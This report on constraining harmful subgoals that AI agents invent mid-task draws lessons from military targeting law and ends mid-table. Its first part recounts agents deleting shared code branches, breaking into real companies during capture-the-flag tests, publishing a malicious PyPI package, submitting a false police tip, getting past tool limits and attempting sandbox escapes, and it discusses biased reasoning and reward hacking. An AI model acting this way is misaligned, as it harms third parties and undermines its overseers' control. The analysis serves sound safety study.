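# Constraining harm from subgoals an agent invents mid-task: lessons from military targeting law

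## Agents that step outside their task

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or filling in forms on websites. The result of each action helps it choose the next. The agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. Its mandate is what the principal asked it to do, together with the limits the principal stated or plainly implied.

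Mandates rarely spell out the steps, so the agent has to adopt subgoals (intermediate aims that help complete the task) and act to reach them. An unplanned action is one that serves a subgoal and that nobody reviewed before the task began. Most unplanned actions are fine, and they are much of the reason to use an agent. A few harm people or systems that have nothing to do with the task.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a table for eight on Saturday, for her father's surprise birthday dinner, at no more than $400. Her favorite restaurant is full. The agent could now adopt the subgoal of getting a table there anyway, which she never mentioned.

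The agent could write to the restaurant in another customer's name and cancel that customer's booking. She would have refused this if asked, and it harms a stranger. Her request does not explicitly forbid it, but her mandate clearly excludes it. The agent could also look up a bus timetable to see whether her guests can reach a second restaurant. She did not list that step either, but she would not mind it. Or the agent could book the second restaurant, as she wanted, and the booking system could send a confirmation to an email address that her father also reads. This would spoil the surprise, but as an accidental effect of a step she had authorized.

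Whether the principal listed a step is therefore a poor guide to whether it does harm. The cancelled booking and the timetable were both unlisted, but only the cancellation did harm, and the confirmation email came from the one step she did ask for. Preventing another such cancellation requires limits on which subgoals the agent may pursue and by what means, while preventing another such email requires a better forecast of what an ordinary action will set off. The timetable needs no remedy. These categories can overlap, since setting off the email would be worse than an accident if the agent had good evidence that the father reads that address, but the distinction makes most of the recorded incidents easier to understand.

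### The recent record

Some of the plainest cases come from programming, where people routinely give agents access to shared systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agents misbehaving, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three entries. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change how a live service's database stores its data.

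Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness: the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended. Its engineers distinguish this from an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. The stolen table and the confirmation email differ in much the same way. In practice, overeagerness and mistakes can be hard to tell apart. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, which may have belonged to somebody else, and tried to delete it. The engineers' defense in either case is to block the action. They also note that overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving carried a little too far.

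Much more serious cases came to light in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations.

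All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organization and bring back secret information, the "flag". Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran it. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

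Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session on the intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that. It did so in four separate runs. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then entered a real security company's database. Publishing the package took most of the session, and one subgoal led to another. The model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It believed for a while that getting the email address required a phone number, which in turn required money. It looked for each of these. The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the exercise machine shut down on schedule. It searched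 for alternatives, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

At the time, Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the model to behave as its developers intend). It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet, so they took whatever they found for part of the exercise. This explanation had some merit, but it was incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account of August 31, listed two faults in the models alongside the operational failure. In a long assessment published on September 9, Anthropic conceded that its July account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

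### "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness"

The September assessment called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The strongest evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history. The copies labeled 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but something about being far into the task kept it from doing so.

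The evidence for recklessness comes from replaying the run from chosen points after editing what the model saw. Researchers added signs that the model was dealing with the real internet just before it committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from taking the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

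Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Asked at various points whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authorization, it answered in every case that its actions were not permitted. Evidence about permission changed its behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. In unedited replays, it acted against the real site, if only by reading pages, about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the figure at about 67%. A banner on the site prohibiting access cut it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

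So a clear limit does work, at least when it is recent. Anthropic also inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had received, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came after the reminder, it stopped in 40%. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to control an agent through instructions at the start of a long task, since these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

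Anthropic later found a fourth incident, among transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving another machine the same network address. It recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. An authorized step had accidentally created the conditions for a harmful subgoal, and the agent had no working way to stop.

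Letting an agent stop seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that an exercise is solvable, on the grounds that agents facing an impossible one often look for other ways to complete it.

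A separate case suggests that wrong information about internet access does not explain most of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations.

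### How often, and why

Seven runs out of several hundred million transcripts suggest that such incidents are rare, but they don't show how a model behaves under the conditions that produce them. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions for its September assessment. In one, the model faces a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counts a run if the model takes at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set consists of ordinary software and data tasks that the model cannot complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

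| Claude model | Severely harmful action, capture-the-flag replication | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out for its poor result in the first column, and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do much better than it in both columns. The models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but still did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so it is doubtful that staying within a mandate is one trait that a single test could measure.

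The absolute rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tries to provoke bad behavior. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior would carry over to cases where its reasoning treats the system as real.

Anthropic found no single root cause but mainly suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to collect the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. Flawed training tasks may have been common enough to matter. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged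 more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

Another contributing cause, the omission of certain training tasks, bears more directly on how much freedom to give an agent. Anthropic had prepared tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic is now fairly confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

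### Real websites, and the limits of a list

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which were less harmful. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the summer's incidents. That judgment is difficult to check because the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic has switched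 off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably.

One of these cases shows how a list of prohibitions fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the police tip form there to submit an invented sighting of someone near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which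 a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Adding forms to the list would cover too much, because searching a library catalogue means submitting a form, and so does almost any other task on a web page. The tip was harmful because it was false and because police officers act on what people send them. To capture that, the list's author would have to sort actions by their consequences in each place the agent will visit, before anyone knows which places those are. Similarly, deleting a branch is routine if the branch is the agent's own but destructive if a colleague is working on it.

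Subgoals also tend to come from obstacles the principal did not foresee, such as a full restaurant or a target machine that shuts down after 24 hours. Nobody writing rules for a hacking exercise would have thought to forbid raising money for a phone number. A complete list of prohibitions would need to cover every obstacle and every way around it, and a more capable agent will find more of those ways.

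Even a prohibition that covers the case can fail if the agent decides it doesn't apply. When Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning, the excuses it recorded included "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

Lists of prohibitions can still help. The operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 was a prohibition, and Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly explained what was in and out of scope. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Forbidding an act by name is easy when the act is foreseeable and always wrong, but harder when it is difficult to foresee or wrong only in some circumstances.

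The opposite policy is to forbid every step that the principal has not listed. This blocks harmful steps that nobody foresaw, and it would have prevented the false tip. But the principal then has to work out the whole task in advance, which is most of the labor the agent was supposed to save. The dinner agent would stop on learning that the restaurant was full, and it could not look up a bus. If an agent looking for a fault in a program read something in one file that pointed to a second, it could not open the second. A strict list would even rule out steps that reduce harm, such as checking who owns a system before touching it, unless someone had remembered to include them. Broader permissions ("may make bookings") restore some usefulness but also allow bad subgoals again, since an agent that may make bookings may also hold tables at ten restaurants and use only one. The agent could instead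 ask the principal about each unlisted step, but people who face constant permission prompts stop reading them closely. Neither kind of list provides a way to judge an unlisted step when it comes up.

Armed forces have standing rules for attacking targets that were not in the plan. Suppose an aircraft crew is flying to a target that a headquarters has studied and approved, and sees a rocket launcher being set up beside an apartment block. No commander can list every such target beforehand. Limiting crews to listed targets would leave the launcher free to fire, but letting them attack whatever seems useful to the mission could kill people in the apartments for very little military gain. The rules therefore set out who may approve such an attack, on what evidence and at what risk to bystanders, within a process called dynamic targeting. The law of war, which lies behind these rules, applies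 to armed conflict. It does not govern civilian software agents or require companies to design them in any particular way. This report uses it as a developed institutional model for a problem with a similar structure. Applying any of its rules to software is an argument by analogy, which has to be made separately for each rule.

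## How a planned attack is reviewed

When armed forces have time, they use deliberate targeting, in which planners select a target and a commander approves the attack in advance. The process for unplanned targets is a faster version of this one. The same law applies to both, but it is easier to follow when there is more time.

Suppose an enemy army keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, across the street from a row of houses, and an air force wants to destroy the warehouse next week. Most of the legal questions its planners face come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In *On Target*, Schmitt and Widmar (2014) counted 173 of 193 states as parties. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey were not among them.

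Most of the rules are also customary law, which binds every state, including these. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires it. According to Schmitt and Widmar, the states outside the treaty accept nearly all of its targeting rules as customary, and the customary rules are very similar in civil wars and wars between states. The United States disputes a few of the rules.

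### The legal tests

The planners must first establish that the warehouse is a military objective. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, it must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse is normally civilian, but storing rockets is a military use. If the army takes the rockets away and does not mean to come back, the warehouse is civilian again.

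The second part is easy to neglect. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will eventually cross, but it is unclear whether destroying it would hinder the enemy at all. The first part is disputed. The United States counts objects that help sustain the enemy's war effort, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, its main doctrine on targeting, acknowledges that the treaty definition does not mention them. For people, the corresponding question is whether they are civilians. An attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

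Article 57(2)(a) adds three duties for those who plan or decide on an attack. The first is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Schmitt and Schauss read this as a separate duty that continues even after the planners have enough evidence to attack. If a drone could easily settle the remaining doubt about the warehouse, the air force has to send it.

The planners must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, as far as feasible, even if the original plan was lawful. They might use a smaller bomb, or approach from an angle at which a miss would land in a field. Article 57(3) extends this duty to the choice of target. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. For example, cutting the only road out of the warehouse might keep the rockets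 from their launchers as well as bombing the warehouse would. The 2016 edition of the US Defense Department's law of war manual did not accept this rule on target choice as customary law.

The third duty is to refrain from a disproportionate attack. Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Inconvenience does not count. Indirect harm is more disputed. Schmitt and Schauss would include any that is foreseeable, such as people freezing after an attack shuts down a power grid in winter, whereas the US manual left out remote harms because they are hard to predict. To be "excessive", the harm must also be more than slightly greater than the advantage, and a group of experts who wrote a Harvard manual on air warfare described this as a significant imbalance.

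The attacker must give civilians an effective warning if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit one. Here a warning would probably give the army time to move the rockets. Finally, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies to everyone with control over the attack, which can include the aircrew as well as the headquarters that sent them.

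Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. In US practice the adviser is the staff judge advocate, a military lawyer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want this lawyer consulted at every level of command, but the commander makes the decision.

### What is feasible, and what was foreseeable

Several of these duties require only what is "feasible". Early drafts were stricter, and one from 1956 called for "all possible precautions". Government experts objected in 1972 that absolute duties would be unworkable in war. The diplomats who wrote the final text chose "feasible" over "reasonable", which some of them found too subjective. A 1980 treaty on conventional weapons defined feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Britain and France adopted this definition for the Protocol.

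Planners may weigh the harm a precaution is likely to prevent against the time and money it requires and the danger it creates for their own forces. Schmitt and Schauss call extreme the view of some writers that any extra danger to the attacker makes a precaution infeasible. They seem right, because taking a closer look at a target often puts someone in danger, so on that view the duty to take precautions would require very little.

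The proportionality rule compares the harm an attacker expects with the advantage it anticipates, so the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker could reasonably have foreseen from the information available at the time. If the planners had good evidence that the houses were empty, and a family returned an hour before the strike, the family's deaths would not in themselves make the attack unlawful. An attack expected to kill thirty people for a trivial gain would be unlawful even if the bomb failed to explode. The attacker cannot escape responsibility by staying ignorant, because the duty to verify requires it to seek information.

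### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never applied these rules literally, and that the drafters left open how much doubt is too much. A literal reading would rule out a great many attacks, since some doubt usually remains.

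Britain presumes that a person is a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The 2016 US manual denied that customary law presumes civilian status for either people or objects, although it also prohibited attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, records that its experts agreed the presumption for people was customary but disagreed about the one for objects.

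Some scholars have proposed more exact standards. Geoffrey Corn, for example, borrows from American search law, under which the police need stronger evidence for greater intrusions. He would accept something like reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who appear to be taking part in the fighting. For unconventional targets far from active hostilities, he would ask for something like clear and convincing proof.

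Adil Haque argues that before anyone is attacked, the evidence that they are a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and must be reliable enough to support a belief. This is the minimum, and the required certainty rises quickly as the target becomes less important. He reasons that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one, even one who may go on to kill.

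### The six phases

The US military builds these tests into its joint targeting cycle. The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

| Phase | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Strategic guidance from the president and the secretary of defense | What the operation should achieve, which targets have priority, and who may validate them | The commander's targeting guidance |
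| 2. Target development | The guidance, and intelligence about the enemy | Which objects are valid targets, and in what order of priority | A draft list, with a folder on each target |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | The target folders | Which weapons or other means could work, and with what side effects | Options, with estimates of their effects |
| 4. Commander's decision | The draft list and the options | Whether to approve the list, and which forces to assign | Orders to units |
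| 5. Planning and execution | The orders | How to carry out the attack, and whether the target is still valid | Mission reports |
| 6. Combat assessment | Mission reports and new intelligence | What the attack achieved and what it damaged | Damage assessments, and any recommendation to attack again |

The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the military was still teaching the same six phases in August 2026. The syllabus lists the publication without a date. There may be a newer edition that the public cannot see, because online access to current joint publications requires a government access card, according to a chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025).

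In phase 2, analysts assess how much the enemy's rocket force depends on the warehouse and how soon the enemy could replace it. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts have misunderstood what the building is for, or that civilians also use it, intelligence agencies can vet the target. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how forces may fight.

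A target that passes goes onto one of two lists. The joint target list holds valid targets without restrictions. The restricted target list holds those that forces may attack only within stated limits, for example without using cluster munitions. The air, land and sea forces nominate targets from both lists for a given period, and the staff merges the nominations into a single prioritized list. If this list contains more targets than the force can attack, the staff draws a line where it expects resources to run out. Urgent new targets can still displace those above the line.

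The no-strike list records objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the war. The staff updates it continuously. If enemy soldiers moved into a listed school, the school could lose its protection, but the commander would have to request its removal from the list before authorizing an attack on it. If a strike on the warehouse would damage a listed clinic nearby, the planners have to take steps to reduce the damage.

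### Collateral damage estimates and approval

In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon would destroy the warehouse, and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The estimate accounts for the weapon, how far the houses are from the blast, how densely people live there and how sturdy the buildings are. Staff make a separate estimate for each type of weapon under consideration, so planners can see how much harm a smaller bomb would avoid.

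The estimate helps determine how senior the person approving the attack must be. If the expected damage exceeds limits set for the region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president. But the estimate does not determine whether the attack is lawful, because it covers only one side of the proportionality test. One expected death could be excessive if the warehouse holds a few old rockets, while ten might not be if the army is about to fire hundreds of them at a city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore rule out deciding on a strike by a numerical process alone.

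The commander can approve the list, reject it or change it, and may delegate this power. Orders then go to the units, whose planners check again that the target still matters and is where the intelligence placed it. The earlier approval no longer applies if, for example, a warehouse has since become a shelter. Forces also deal with unplanned targets in Phase 5, under separate arrangements for who may approve an attack. After the strike, the staff assesses the collateral damage along with the military results, so it can in principle compare its forecast with what happened.

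Much of this procedure is policy, which a government can change by itself. Additional Protocol I does not require six phases, target lists or referral to a president. A commander who skipped them would disobey orders but not necessarily violate the law of war. Policy can also be stricter than the law. In 2013, the White House allowed counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities only with "near certainty" that they would not hurt non-combatants, whereas the law of war permits some expected civilian harm. The no-strike list combines law and policy, since a place may be on it because the law protects it or because bombing it would offend a friendly government.

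### Writing uncertainty as formulas

The air force will rarely be sure that the rockets are still in the warehouse, that the bomb will destroy them or that nobody is at home across the street. Schmitt and Schauss wrote four comparisons to show how this uncertainty should affect the decision. Each multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the attacker sure enough of the target? | Yes, if (value of the desired effect × its probability) > (value of the harm from a mistaken identification × its probability) |
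| Is the attack disproportionate? | Yes, if the sum of (value of each civilian or civilian object at risk × probability of harm) is excessive relative to (value of the desired effect × its probability) |
| Is a precaution infeasible? | Yes, if the sum of (each military cost × its probability) is excessive relative to the sum of (value of each civilian or civilian object at risk × probability of harm) |
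| May the attacker omit a warning? | Yes, if the sum of (each military cost × its probability) is excessive relative to the sum of (each bad effect on the civilian population × its probability) |

The probability of the desired effect is the product of three terms: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the attack destroys it, and the degree to which destroying it brings about the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the air force is 90% sure the building holds rockets and 80% sure of destroying it, and that losing these rockets would go halfway toward stopping the enemy's bombardment. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the overall prospect can be poor even when each term looks fairly good. The probability of destroying a civilian building by mistake is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With these numbers, the attack passes the first comparison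 as long as the harm from a mistake is less than 4.5 times the value of the desired effect.

The second comparison rests on one side of a dispute among the Tallinn experts over how to count uncertain harm. Most of them thought harm is either expected and counts in full, or speculative and does not count. For a strike with a 20% chance of killing ten civilians, planners would then have to enter ten deaths or none. A minority would discount the harm according to its probability, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with the minority. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would hamper armies too much, while ignoring it would disregard a real danger to civilians. They add that commanders already consider probability in practice.

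Because the test is whether the harm or burden is "excessive," close cases favor the attacker in the second comparison and civilians in the third. An attack is lawful even if its expected harm to civilians slightly outweighs its military advantage, and the attacker must take a precaution even if its military burden slightly outweighs the harm it would prevent.

Schmitt and Schauss warn several times against using the formulas to calculate an answer. They offer the formulas as a "cognitive framework" and set no threshold for certainty, because nobody can measure the values involved. They also describe their ideas as tentative.

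The first comparison is the most doubtful, because a sufficiently important target could justify attacking a building that is probably a home, as long as the evidence of military use is more than speculation. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a highly valuable target may justify a significant risk of misidentification, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Haque's approach avoids this problem when the target is a person, since the evidence must clearly point to a lawful target before the target's importance matters.

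### Comparing harm with advantage

The figure of 4.5 also depends on someone being able to express the value of a weakened bombardment in houses or lives. Some of the delegates who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 objected to the proportionality rule because it required commanders to compare things that have no common measure. They also feared that an attacker could overcome any protection for civilians by claiming a large enough advantage. Schmitt and Schauss consider these concerns fair. They point out that even civilian harms are hard to compare with each other, such as damage to one electrical substation and damage to several empty warehouses.

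The usual reply is that the rule calls for a judgment, and the standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances. Schmitt and Schauss take this standard partly from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's 2003 judgment in the case of Stanislav Galić. Outsiders can check a decision against it, because a commander who sincerely believes that any gain is worth any number of deaths will still fail the test. It also settles extreme cases, such as flattening a street of occupied houses to destroy one rifle, which no reasonable commander would do.

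This only partly answers the objection, because two reasonable commanders could still disagree about the warehouse, and the standard would not determine which was right. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which prepared the first drafts of the Protocol, conceded in its commentary that the rule leaves "a fairly broad margin of judgment". During the negotiations, it defended the rule on practical grounds. It would have preferred no civilian losses at all, but it thought that an impracticable rule demanding this would make the law neither more credible nor more effective.

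## Who authorizes an attack that was not planned

When an air force has a week to study a warehouse, a board can validate the target and a commander can approve the attack before anyone takes off. A rocket launcher that an aircraft crew spots beside an apartment block may fire and drive away within minutes. Staff handle such targets through dynamic targeting, the process for targets that nobody selected in time for the current plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, its steps differ from those of deliberate targeting in timing but not in substance. This is broadly true of what the staff must check, but less true of how closely they can check it and who makes the decision.

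### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The Air Force issues an order for each day's flying, usually after three or four days of preparation. Any target identified after the order is issued is handled through dynamic targeting, whether or not it moves. For example, planners can often schedule an attack on a mobile launcher, while an ordinary building may become a target only when an enemy commander enters it.

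The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide planned targets into scheduled targets, which have a set time of attack, and on-call targets, which have a plan but no set time. A mobile missile that the enemy is known to have but nobody has located could be an on-call target. When it appears, the crew attacks it through the dynamic targeting process, even though most of the planning was done beforehand.

Targets of opportunity also come in two kinds. An unscheduled target is already on the joint target list or the restricted target list, but nobody nominated it for the current period, it did not make the final list, or nobody expected to be able to reach it. An unanticipated target is on neither list because nobody knew about it or expected to find it in the area.

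If the launcher is unscheduled, analysts have already studied and validated it and the staff can look up any restrictions, but if it is unanticipated, they have to start from nothing. The Joint Chiefs want the same general standards of intelligence work in both cases but accept less detail when time is short. The intelligence is sufficient once it meets the operational and legal requirements for the attack.

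### The six steps

| Step | What staff and crews do | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something and judge whether it could be a target | A potential target |
| Fix | Confirm what it is and where it is | Positive identification, a location precise enough for an attack, and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed |
| Track | Keep watching it | An unbroken track and an updated estimate of the time left |
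| Target | Validate it, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and seek approval | A validated target and a decision to attack |
| Engage | Send the order and carry it out | A completed attack |
| Assess | Look at the result | A first estimate of the damage, and sometimes a recommendation to attack again |

Planned targets also go through these steps, mainly to confirm earlier decisions. The Air Force encourages overlapping the steps because it may have only minutes to act.

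Positive identification means confirming from observed evidence that an object is what the attacker believes it is. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, including certainty about both its function and its location. Neither a reliable report of a launcher somewhere in the district nor a clear picture of an unknown truck would be enough.

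Commanders can ask for more evidence of what a target is. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, whose writers have served in military operations, gives the example of an attack on a building that nobody can watch directly. The crew might need two kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about an enemy meeting there. The identification must also remain valid until the attack. If a drone loses sight of the launcher behind the apartments, the staff must identify it again, since the next truck to emerge could be a different one.

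An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs accept a much shorter approval process in such cases. A single aircraft may carry out all six steps. This saves time, but the crew who first took the truck for a launcher may then supply most of the evidence for attacking it.

### Sorting an emerging target

The Joint Chiefs call a new detection an emerging target once it looks promising enough to evaluate. During the find step, the staff sort it in one of five ways:

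- It matches a target in the plan. The staff validate it and confirm the planned action, or they redirect or cancel the mission.
- It was not in the plan, but it could be a target and needs a quick response. It continues through the dynamic steps.
- It could be a target but does not need a quick response, as with a newly discovered bunker that will still be there next week. The staff pass it to deliberate targeting.
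- Nobody can yet tell what it is. Sensors stay on it, and it remains in the find step.
- It is not a target. The staff discard it, or add it to the no-strike list if it is something like an unrecorded clinic.

Only the first two can lead directly to an attack on the current mission. Doubt leads to more observation, and a target that can wait goes back for the fuller review. Adding the clinic to the no-strike list also means the next crew will not have to identify it themselves.

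This arrangement is weak because the staff sort targets when they know least about them. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that an emerging target's importance and urgency are often unclear at first. If the staff wrongly decide that the suspected launcher cannot wait, they also leave less time to check whether it is a launcher.

### Validation before approval

A target that passes the find step still needs validation. At the start of the target step, operations staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement, and the no-strike and restricted lists. The Air Force expects them to cover everything that validation and list approval would cover for a planned target. They must also estimate collateral damage and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Because it involves so many checks, the target step can be the longest of the six.

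This applies even to a target that a board approved earlier. A launcher that was in an empty field then may now be beside the apartments.

Many of the limits that the staff check come from the rules of engagement, in which governments and commanders combine the law with policy and military aims. The rules can restrict the kinds of target, the area, the time of day and the munitions. NATO never allows its targeting guidance to be more permissive than the law. In Afghanistan in July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal used a tactical directive, which is a similar instrument, to limit air and artillery strikes on residential compounds to a few conditions, which remained secret. The directive also prohibited force against mosques and other religious sites, except in self-defense.

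The Air Force concedes that dynamic targeting allows less analysis of details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, and that a diverted aircraft may be carrying the wrong munitions. These affect civilians as well as the mission. As Just Security explains, a delayed fuse can make a bomb explode inside a building, where the walls contain some of the blast, and the right direction of attack can send fragments away from nearby homes. So even when the staff answer every question on the list, haste can leave the people in the apartments less protected.

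### Who holds engagement authority

Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target at a given level of expected harm. For planned targets, the air commander normally gives this authority to the aircrews with the day's order, so they can attack within their instructions without asking again. For an unplanned target, the crew may need clearance from an operations center, a control aircraft or a forward air controller on the ground. The U.S. Air Force wants the authority held by whoever has the best information and can speak directly to the crew.

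NATO delegates in advance the authority to approve unplanned attacks. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets and the permitted level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe passes this authority to the task force commander, but may keep some of it. The task force commander can delegate lower levels of authority to the component commanders, who lead the air or land forces, for example. A commander refers any target that exceeds their authority to the next commander up.

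Individual countries can add their own conditions. A task force commander might hold NATO's authority to attack the launcher and still need permission from the country whose aircraft is overhead.

NATO's doctrine includes a sample matrix for time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that the commander will divert forces to attack them.

| Priority | Target | Who may approve the attack | Instruction |
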